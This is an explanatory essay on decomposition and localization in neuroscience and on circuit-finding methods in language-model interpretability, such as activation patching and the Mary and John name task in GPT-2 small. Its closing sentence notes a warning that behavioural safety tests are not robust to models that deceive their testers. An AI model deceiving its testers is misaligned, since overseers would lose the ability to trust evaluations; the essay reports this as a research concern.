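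| **B2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | – |

The cubicles start at 30, 20, 16 and 10 °C. In the first minute A1 cools by about 2.03 degrees, 2 of them due to A2, so a prediction that ignored room B would get 98% of the change right. After ten minutes room A is at about 25 °C throughout and room B at about 13 °C. The whole building takes about 17 hours to reach 19 °C, and during that time the average temperature of room A depends only on the average of room B, not on how B1 differs from B2. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when, as here, its components behave almost independently in the short run and each responds only to the others' overall state in the long run.

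If the walls are as thin as the partitions, every 0.1 in the table becomes 20. A1 then cools by 8.8 degrees in the first minute, and A2 still accounts for only 2 of them. Within three minutes every cubicle is within a tenth of a degree of 19 °C, so the rooms never settle separately. Grouping A1 with B2 also makes as much sense as grouping it with A2. Zednik, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, points out that interactions this uniform may give investigators no good reason to draw component boundaries in one place rather than another.

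Simon thought most complex systems in nature would be nearly decomposable, and Bechtel reviews Simon's two arguments for this in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*. In the first, two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts each. Tempus's watch falls apart if he is interrupted before placing the last part. Hora first builds assemblies of about ten parts that hold together by themselves. If interruptions come once every 100 steps on average, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes an assembly nine times out of ten. Evolution should likewise produce complex organisms much faster if it can build them from stable pieces.

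Bechtel replies that evolution seldom joins independent pieces, and that when it does, they don't stay independent. Mitochondria probably descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, but they now depend on proteins that the host cell makes, and some of their DNA has moved to the cell's nucleus. More often, an existing part is duplicated during development, and the copies gradually specialise while staying connected.

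Simon's second argument was that we might be unable to understand complex systems that are not nearly decomposable. That may be true, but it is no evidence that the brain is nearly decomposable. If we could understand only nearly decomposable systems, scientists' successes would mostly involve such systems even if many others were not.

### Decomposition as a bet

Bechtel and Richardson treat near-decomposability as a working assumption that may turn out to be false. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, explains why they think it is worth making anyway. Researchers can't examine every possible mechanism, and the assumption helps them choose what to try first.

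The simplest hypothesis to try is direct localization, which assigns a whole capacity to one place. Franz Joseph Gall and the other phrenologists, for example, gave each mental faculty its own organ in the brain. Even a correct direct localization explains little, because it identifies where something happens but not how. Ylikoski therefore thinks its failure is more informative than its success. If no single place is responsible for a capacity, the researcher has probably divided the capacity wrongly or not divided it enough. Researchers can also learn more easily from the failure of a simple hypothesis, because a complicated one can fail in many ways.

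Researchers have mistaken such failures for evidence against all localization. Bechtel recounts how Pierre Flourens removed parts of pigeons' brains in the early nineteenth century and found that the damage to their abilities depended on how much of the cerebrum he removed, not on which part. In the twentieth century Karl Lashley held a similar view of the cortex outside the basic sensory and motor areas. But neuroscientists who recorded from single cells later found areas beyond the primary visual cortex that respond to motion, colour, shape or the identity of objects. Flourens's and Lashley's results do not exclude such areas, because a lesion that destroys a little of each of many small specialised areas will also reduce performance in proportion to its size.

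If localization keeps failing, researchers can reconsider the phenomenon. Ylikoski cites a suggestion by Cummins and two colleagues that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent modules rather than a single system. Most of these modules would guide quick actions and contribute nothing to the three-dimensional scene we experience. If so, a search for each module's role in producing that scene would fail because most of them have no such role.

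Researchers could instead conclude that the brain has no separate operations to find. Ylikoski rejects this because the extreme version, on which any piece of brain can do any job, is known to be false, and because nobody has much idea how to study such a system. The difficulty of studying such a system justifies continuing to look for operations, but it doesn't make them more likely to exist. The search also needs a stopping point, because a researcher who responds to every failure by dividing the capacity further could go on forever. Ylikoski agrees that repeated failure should eventually worry us, but thinks that cognitive neuroscience is too young for that.

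### Explanations that assign no operations

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, the philosophers Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience already has good explanations that violate both. Mechanists must then either stretch their concept of mechanistic explanation or admit that it has counterexamples. A sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, argues that the problem comes from complex biological systems themselves, not from describing them as networks.

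Critics of this kind, whom *Getting over Atomism* calls holists, point out that what a part of a complex system does can depend on events elsewhere in the system, on the precise timing of the part's interactions, and on the overall pattern of connections.

A ring of 1,000 neurons, each connected to its ten nearest neighbours, illustrates how a pattern of connections might explain something. Two thirds of the possible connections among any neuron's neighbours exist, so the neurons form tight local clusters. But a signal must pass through about 50 connections, on average, to get from one neuron to another. If the same number of connections ran between neurons chosen at random, the average route would be about three connections, but the clusters would disappear. Rerouting just a few of the ring's connections at random makes the average route much shorter and leaves most of the clustering intact.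 The result is called a small-world network, and Bechtel cites several kinds of evidence that the brain is one.

Someone can explain why signals spread quickly through a small-world network by citing its short routes, without assigning an operation to any neuron. Epidemiologists have explained the spread of diseases in the same way. However, two networks can have identical clustering and route lengths and still turn the same inputs into different outputs. A small-world explanation accounts for how fast activity spreads, and perhaps for the disorders of connectivity that Silberstein and Chemero have in mind. To explain a capacity such as adding two numbers, we would still want to know what the neurons do with the signals.

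Bechtel accepts much of the holists' evidence. The brain has as many connections running backwards through the supposed stages of visual processing as forwards, and its regions are active even when nothing stimulates them. He concludes that brain regions are less independent than Simon's components, and that what a region does varies substantially with its interactions. But he thinks small-world organisation also explains how regions can specialise, because neurons in a cluster can work closely together while a few long connections let other regions influence them. He calls the resulting accounts dynamic mechanistic explanations, which still assign operations to parts but describe each part by its place in an active network.

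Whether this stretches the concept of mechanism depends on the definition one starts from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the minimal definition in common use leaves out an earlier requirement that the parts be separable, so mechanisms can be nearly decomposable to different degrees. On that definition, Silberstein and Chemero's first premise is false. But classifying the system as a mechanism is little help to a functional analyst, who still needs to find out whether she can test a proposed operation without knowing the state of the whole system at the time.

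Zednik's reply is more useful to her because he describes a case. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer built a simulated agent with 14 neurons that moves left and right beneath a falling object. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that selects the best performers over many generations, produced agents that catch circles and avoid diamonds. They move back and forth under the object several times before catching or avoiding it. Sixteen equations describe the agent and its surroundings completely, but they don't show why it scans like this. The neurons all affect one another, and every movement changes what the agent senses next.

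Beer explained the scanning by dividing the set-up into just two components, the agent and its environment. For each position of the object, he calculated the velocity the agent would settle into if its input stayed fixed. He then drew the agent's actual paths over a map of these velocities. When the agent enters a region where the mapped velocity points opposite to its motion, it turns round if it stays there long enough and overshoots if it doesn't. Changing these regions changes which objects the agent classifies correctly, in ways Beer could predict.

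Zednik takes this as a counterexample to the idea that mechanistic explanation works only for systems that are at least nearly decomposable. He argues that Simon's categories describe how strongly components interact, whereas what scientists can take apart also depends on their methods, which improve. The example supports him on that point, but it offers less support for localizing operations in a brain, since Beer succeeded by treating all 14 neurons as one component. Beer explained what the agent as a whole contributes to scanning without dividing that contribution among its neurons.

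### One part, many operations

Even separate operations may share parts. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson uses the term "neural reuse" for the brain's use of the same local circuit for many different purposes. The same could happen in the vending machine, where one step adds a coin to the running total and another subtracts £1.30 to find the change. A single circuit could do both if a control signal switched it between adding and subtracting.

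Reuse is a problem for localization, and some philosophers think it is also a problem for mechanism. *Getting over Atomism* quotes Weiskopf's 2016 remark that assigning several functions to one structure violates "the specialization of functional parts that mechanism requires". Ylikoski sees no conflict, because many processes can use the same subtask. Localization requires that researchers can say what a region does, but the region can do it for more than one capacity.

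Whether that is enough depends on the kind of reuse. Anderson originally proposed that a circuit does one fairly simple thing for every capacity that uses it. If so, researchers only have to find one fixed description general enough to cover all its uses. But if a circuit does different things at different times, as the vending machine's does, no fixed description will be correct. Burnston's advice to split a system up only within a context suits this case. Following it for the vending machine would mean finding the control signal.

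Both kinds of reuse weaken the evidence from damage. If the shared circuit breaks, the machine miscounts coins and also gives the wrong change, so an investigator who relied on double dissociation would find no sign that counting coins and calculating change are separate operations. She also could not conclude that they are the same operation just because one circuit is active in both.

### A neuroscientist's look at a microprocessor

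One response to these difficulties is to postpone the question of operations and first collect complete data about the parts. In neuroscience this has meant recording from more and more neurons and mapping every connection. This approach is hard to evaluate on a brain because nobody knows what the right answer looks like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried it on a microprocessor, a system that people designed.

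They chose the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). That team used the resulting wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

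Engineers know exactly how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit adds the numbers in two small stores called registers and saves the result. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this.

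They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. For the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

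(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that some are. Each transistor helps to perform some simple function, such as adding two digits, and presumably a few of these functions are needed to start one game but not the others. Testing the same lesions on a fourth game would probably sort the transistors into different groups.

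The other methods found patterns too. Some transistors switched more often at certain levels of screen brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over small areas of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves and were by-products of the computation. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

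A method for inferring which areas influence which did somewhat better. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but knowing about them wouldn't tell someone that it fetches and carries out instructions.

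### How far the comparison goes

Jonas and Kording list many differences between chips and brains. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains can reorganise after damage. Most of these differences make the chip easier to analyse, so a method that fails on it deserves some suspicion. But a method could also depend on something that brains have and chips lack. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we do not know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it does not, a method's failure to find the chip's hierarchy is weak evidence about whether it would find whatever organisation the brain has.

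The lesion experiment was also crude. The test ended with the first picture, so a transistor needed only for keeping score would count among the 1,565 that made no difference. And a transistor stuck in the "on" position may send false signals as well as failing to do its own job, so a game might crash because of those signals.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that a few seconds of a game with nobody playing it is hardly behaviour. They argue that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and how everything responds to the joystick during play. She would then work out what the processor has to do to produce this, and only after that examine the chip.

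This is good advice for copying the game, but it would not lead straight to the chip's design either. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, and the same chip runs Space Invaders when given a different program. An analysis of the game might list operations such as moving a barrel and checking whether it has hit the player, but no unit on the chip is dedicated to either. The registers and adders explain the chip's capacity to carry out any sequence of instructions from a fixed set, which a person might never guess from watching all three games. Jonas and Kording's own suggestion is better. They say that lesions would be far more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which instructions the chip was executing. If the chip only added, for example, damage to the adder would show up as wrong sums.

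### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues used the microprocessor study to support a broader complaint that neuroscientists have put techniques for recording and manipulating neurons ahead of the study of behaviour. They would keep those techniques, but they hold that in most cases researchers should first analyse what an animal does and propose how it might do it, because one circuit can contribute to several behaviours and different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Neural data alone will not show which of the many patterns in the data matter.

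Their best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this time difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to detectors that each respond only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the strongest response comes from the detector whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. Each detector therefore stands for one direction. Jeffress's proposal specified two operations, delaying signals and detecting when they coincide, and physiologists who looked for them in the owl's brain largely confirmed it.

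Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised these operations from recordings and anatomy alone. They may be right, but researchers later found that gerbils solve the same problem by a different method. Both animals can tell left from right by the timing of sounds, so that capacity alone does not determine which method an animal uses. Jeffress's analysis gave physiologists something definite to look for, but they still had to look inside each animal to find out whether it was there.

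Work on weakly electric fish also went back and forth between behaviour and the brain. These fish produce an electric field and sense objects by the distortions those objects cause. For years experimenters applied distortions across the whole body, which the fish treats as signals from other fish, whereas prey distorts only a small patch of the field. After researchers tracked hunting fish and calculated what their sense organs would detect, they began using small distortions and discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats the two kinds of signal differently.

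Researchers interpreted mirror neurons without first analysing the behaviour the cells were supposed to explain. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that the cells enable monkeys to understand others' intentions. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent test of whether the monkey understood anything. The researchers had recorded how the cells responded, but had only assumed that the monkey had the capacity to understand.

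### Starting from a wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that our understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour "remains frustratingly incomplete". A wiring diagram shows which neurons could influence which, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists cannot yet measure these responses across a whole nervous system. Jonas and Kording had an advantage with the chip because they knew exactly how a transistor behaves.

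The worm's map has still helped explain particular capacities. Zednik describes how Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer used it to study klinotaxis, in which a worm sweeps its head from side to side and steers towards the source of a chemical. They began with 274 neurons that might be relevant: 12 that sense chemicals, 28 that move the head and neck, and 234 in between. They kept only the few sensory and motor neurons that earlier experiments had associated with klinotaxis. They then removed neurons with few outgoing connections and those not directly connected to a sensory or motor neuron.

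This left a small circuit that included two types of intermediate neuron, AIY and AIZ. Biologists had already implicated both types by destroying neurons in experiments, although Izquierdo and Beer had not used those results to choose the neurons. With suitable connection strengths, the circuit also steered a simulated worm towards the source much as real worms steer.

Zednik presents this as an alternative to decomposition, since the parts were known from the start and the task was to select among them. But Izquierdo and Beer did not start from the parts alone. They had to choose klinotaxis before they could discard anything, and they already had an idea of the operations from an earlier study, in which Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery evolved simulated worms with no intermediate neurons. All 77 successful circuits in that study worked in the same basic way. A rise in the chemical's concentration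 made the worm turn towards the source, a fall made it turn away, and the sweeping of the head continually produced rises and falls. The later circuit turned out to work this way too. When pruning, Izquierdo and Beer also assumed that klinotaxis uses short, well-connected routes, so if the worm uses a longer one, they discarded it.

### What each order of work assumes

Research that starts from behaviour assumes that investigators have described the right capacity and can think of the right kind of operation before seeing the parts. Jeffress could think of one because sound takes time to travel and one delay can cancel another. Nobody could do the same for fermentation until chemists knew which changes organic molecules undergo. Such research also assumes that the operations are separate enough for a change in one to show up in behaviour without changes in the others masking it.

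Research that starts from the parts assumes that investigators know which things to treat as parts. On the chip, an adder is a more informative unit than a transistor, but a wiring diagram doesn't show which transistors form the adder. This research also assumes that investigators have measured the properties that matter, and that the animal is using the relevant operations during the measurements. Investigators must also be able to recognise an operation when they find it, which is also the main difficulty for researchers who try to infer a trained neural network's computations from its parts.

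Neither order guarantees that these assumptions are true, and successful research has often relied on both. Zednik recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s. They classified the cells by what made them respond, such as a spot of light in one place or a bar at a certain angle, but did not work out what the cells were doing together. In 1980 David Marr and Ellen Hildreth started instead from the task. They argued that a system can find the edges in an image by blurring it slightly and then locating the places where brightness changes most sharply, and they showed how pairs of Hubel and Wiesel's simplest cells could do this. The discovery of the parts came about twenty years before this account of their function. But Hubel and Wiesel found the parts by showing animals patterns of light, so they had already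 assumed that the cells were for seeing.

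## Stating what a neural network does before looking inside it

Researchers who study a trained neural network have much the same access to it as Jonas and Kording had to their simulated microprocessor. They can record every value inside it, change one and run the network again. But they have no design to check their conclusions against. People specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms. Researchers therefore have to say for themselves what the network does, and they can get this wrong much as people did with Clever Hans.

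### Components, circuits and patching

A language model takes a text and gives a score, called a logit, to every word that might come next. The higher a word's logit, the more probable the model makes that word. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

GPT-2 small, a heavily studied model from 2019, has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each word separately. For every word, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each head and MLP reads this list and adds its output to it, so later components can use what earlier ones added.

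A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Most methods of finding one rely on activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary". The researcher runs the model three times (the numbers here are invented):

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original sentence. The logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John".
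2. In the corrupted run, it receives a sentence that lacks the relevant information, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". "Mary" no longer has any lead over "John". The researcher saves the output of every component.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the original sentence again, but the researcher replaces the output of one head with that head's output from the corrupted run. The lead falls to 2.0.

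The head's effect is the patched result minus the clean one, 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the model's preference for "Mary" depends partly on this head. Patching a corrupted value into the clean run in this way tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Researchers also patch a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Repeating this for every component yields a candidate circuit. To test the circuit alone, researchers replace the outputs of everything outside it with corrupted or average values. The circuit is faithful to the extent that the result matches the whole model's behavior.

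### The four choices

Before patching, a researcher must choose a behaviour, a set of inputs, a corrupted comparison and a score. Together, these choices state the phenomenon. The behaviour and the inputs describe a capacity as a function, while the corrupted comparison and the score supply the foils of a contrastive question, which are the alternatives to what the model does. A researcher who patches in values from a sentence with three different names is asking why the model behaves differently when a name is repeated than when none is. If the score is the lead of "Mary" over "John", the researcher is asking why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", rather than to every other word.

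Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They believed their study was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They made the following choices for the task.

| Choice | In the Mary and John study |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Completing the sentence with the name of the person who receives something |
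| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, filled in from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects |
| Corrupted comparison | The same templates with three unrelated names |
| Score | The logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's |

They found a circuit of 26 heads and proposed that it finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. The recipient's name had an average lead of 3.56 in the whole model, and the circuit alone achieved 87% of this. (A lead of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.)

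The choice of corrupted sentences affects which heads seem to matter. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions hardly changed the lead, because the positions they passed on were still correct. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs that carried the wrong position, the lead fell by more than ten times as much. An investigator using only the first comparison would probably have left these heads out of the circuit.

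The score also limits the study to explaining why the model prefers one name to the other, which is only part of completing the sentence. The model succeeds whenever it ranks the recipient above the giver, and GPT-2 small did so on 99.3% of the sentences. But the recipient's name had an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, which may reflect a stricter score, different sentences or both. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything that raises both equally. A head that made the model expect a name would therefore not affect the score, although the model might not produce a name without it.

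### Sentences that repeat both names

A more important limitation of the original inputs was that every sentence named the giver twice and the recipient once, so a model could succeed by avoiding the repeated name. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated the name of the giver, John, instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

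Wang and colleagues tested only the whole model on these passages. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's lead divided by the model's, so a perfect score is 1.

| Times the recipient's name appears | Lead in the whole model | Lead in the circuit alone | Faithfulness |
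|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better on the new sentences than the model it came from, even though discarding every repeated name should have left it with nothing to output. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit alone, which had supplied part of the answer, as the testing procedure did with Clever Hans. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition needed input only from the second occurrence of the giver's name, so the circuit included no path to them from any other word. The test replaced anything arriving along the missing paths, so the circuit, unlike the whole model, did not receive the information that "Mary" was also repeated in the new sentences.

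Searching again with the new sentences produced circuits that used all of the original heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. This looks like one capacity that the first statement described too narrowly. GPT-2 small can pick out the recipient whether or not the recipient's name is repeated, but less reliably when it is repeated.

A circuit can also be faithful on the chosen inputs and still omit components the model can use. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that mainly copy the recipient's name to the output, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then removed the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the whole model. For most sets the two leads stayed close, but a deliberate search for bad cases found some where they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These removals are non-standard conditions,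 and a system's behavior in such conditions is on Craver's checklist.

### Circuits for single sentences

The inputs also mixed two orders of names. The recipient, Mary, comes first in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and second in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported that earlier work had not distinguished the two orders, and found subtle differences between their circuits.

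In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model completed correctly. Without patching, they worked backwards from the answer to identify which earlier outputs made each attention head draw on one word rather than another. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into a larger number of small families that depended on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

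The two families in GPT-2 small share many components, including one of the heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. But this head receives different information in each. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the copying head detects the mark. When the recipient comes first, this mark would be useless, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions of the signals automatically, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

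In a model trained on many languages, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

Whether this makes two phenomena depends on which rule one follows. Craver's rule would split the capacity in two, since two mechanisms seem to underlie it. Colaço would treat the difference in mechanism as a reason to go back and test whether the conditions or the results differ too. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit traced from one order would also work for the other, so even the evidence for two mechanisms could be stronger.

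### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using word frequency instead of name order. In their copying task, the model receives five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated five words with random ones, which removes the clue to the answer.

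They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training text, and added a control condition that drew on all four bands. They then extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits. The models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The extraction algorithm removes a connection whenever corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a set amount.

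At first sight, the models seemed to process rare and common words differently. In four of the five models, circuits for rare words were larger. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Circuits for rarer words worked well on more common ones (92% in the largest model), but circuits for more common words worked less well on rarer ones (72%).

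Further tests suggested that the computation was the same:

- Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The additions improved performance on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on their own.
- The connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
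- In the same four models, when the experimenters replaced the values at the end of one sequence with those from a sequence in another band, the model gave the second sequence's answer at least 94% of the time.

They call the mismatch "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. If two routes through the network carry the same information, the algorithm can remove either one if it keeps the other, and a slight difference in the examples may determine which. This would also explain why circuits from a single band differed so much. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from a band. The larger circuits for rare words contain more of the available connections, so it is not surprising that they transfer better. Neither pattern reappeared consistently in a smaller replication in which models had to choose between "is" and "are".

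A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. So Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two ways of reaching an answer. A cue at the start indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. They trained ten small models, and seven learned both rules. Disabling groups of components confirmed that six of the seven relied on different parts for each rule. In all six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly under the same rule. Adding the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

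Copying rare words and copying common words therefore look like one phenomenon in these models, with word frequency as a modulating condition. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30% on the rarest band of words to 67% on the most common. The larger models scored above 92% on every band, but frequency still had an incidental effect, as all five reached their answers in later layers when the words were rare.

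### Two ways of scoring a circuit

The same study found that a circuit's score can depend greatly on how "running it alone" is defined. Suppose a head sends its output to forty later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. Edge-level scoring leaves those two intact and corrupts the other thirty-eight. Source-level scoring, which is more common, leaves all forty intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

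Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections found in all five conditions at both the edge level and the source level. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% at the edge level, depending on the model, and between 51% and 99% at the source level. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A set of connections that can barely do the task alone may therefore look like an almost complete circuit under source-level scoring. The higher score is evidence that the right heads are in the circuit, but only weak evidence that the listed connections are enough.

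Bayat Makou and colleagues point out most of the limits of these conclusions. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of input variation, mostly with one extraction algorithm. In most models, their transfer test could easily miss an advantage smaller than about two percentage points. The positive control used models trained for the purpose, so it doesn't establish that the tests would detect two mechanisms that developed in ordinary training. They also did not look for specialization at particular word positions or in the separate signals that one component can carry.

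In the Mary and John circuits, Franco and colleagues found the clearest difference in the signals reaching a single head. The word-frequency study did not test that level of detail, so the two results are compatible. Different connections may carry out the same computation, and the same head may take part in different computations. Deciding which of these differences to ignore is another case of the abstraction problem.

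### Unstable circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) question whether a component has a fixed importance. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual Mary and John sentences, and found that a connection's effect varied widely from one sentence to the next. A circuit study normally averages such effects over its inputs and keeps the connections with the largest averages, so small changes to the averages can produce a very different circuit.

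To find out how much the circuit changes, Méloux and colleagues re-ran the whole procedure on 100 datasets, each drawn at random from the original examples with repeats allowed. They also paraphrased the sentences, changed the corruption and varied the settings of the method. They did this for three tasks and three models, two of them versions of Llama 3.2, and the circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

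We cannot tell from their results alone whether the inputs contained one phenomenon or several. Suppose a head changes the lead by −3 when the recipient comes second and has no effect when the recipient comes first. Its average effect over equal numbers of both is −1.5, which matches its effect in neither case. Psychologists had the same problem when they averaged response times over people who searched their memories in different ways. But redundancy can make circuits unstable even when every input requires the same computation, as it seems to have done in the copying task. Distinguishing these explanations requires sorting the inputs and testing each group's circuit on the other groups.

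Another response is to keep only what is stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start with any method of finding circuits and run it on many random selections from the examples. Each run votes on whether each component belongs. If the vote is lopsided enough, they certify the component as in or out, and otherwise they leave it out and record no decision. The certified decisions come with a guarantee that they would stay the same, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, if somebody added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where

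*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

*p* is the probability of leaving out any one example from a run, and *τ* is the share of the vote needed for a decision. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *τ* is 0.95. If somebody alters five examples, the chance that a run includes none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the alteration can affect at most 41% of the runs. A component with more than 95% of the votes would keep at least 54%, a majority. With six altered examples it might lose its majority, so *r* is 5.

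In an image model's circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept components that respond to features such as teeth and dropped an unstable one that responds to birds. Across several image and language models, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary circuits and up to 56% higher accuracy. Some of the largest gains came on unusual images.

The guarantee is useful, but it covers only small changes to one of the four choices. Anani and colleagues can guarantee that a few different examples would not have changed the circuit, but not that the examples all belong to one phenomenon. If nearly every photograph shows a crocodile beside a river, a component that responds to water may be stable. Similarly, a dataset split equally between the two name orders could yield a certified circuit for the mixture.

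### The case for studying behaviour

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is misleading to contrast work on a network's mechanisms with work on its behaviour. Researchers often draw this contrast and think less of behavioural work, for the sound reason that many procedures can produce the same outputs. But patching already depends on behaviour, since its results are changes in the model's output. More importantly, the search for a mechanism usually begins by characterising a phenomenon, and for a language model the phenomenon is something it does with text. Behaviour then continues to constrain hypotheses about the mechanism.

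Williams and colleagues recommend carefully designed studies that map unexpected behaviour in edge cases, identify patterns of breakdown, and look for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, much as Sternberg did with response times. They do not mean benchmark scores, which can miss such breakdowns. For example, GPT-2 small's score of 99.3% on the Mary and John sentences does not show that a second "Mary" would cause problems.

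The Mary and John task is good evidence for their view. Wang and colleagues tried repeating both names only after they had found the circuit, but they admitted that someone could have thought of this test without it. If they had tried it first, their statement of the phenomenon would have included the repeated name as a condition that makes the model less reliable. They could then have used such sentences to find the circuit, which might have included the missing paths from the start. A more thorough study would also vary the number of people, the distance between the names and the kind of word used for each person (for example, "the nurse" instead of "Mary").

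Researchers could vary endless conditions, and behaviour may not reveal which ones matter. GPT-2 small treats the two name orders differently, but someone who only watched it complete sentences correctly would have had little reason to suspect this. More worryingly, Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety tests are not robust to models that deceive their testers.

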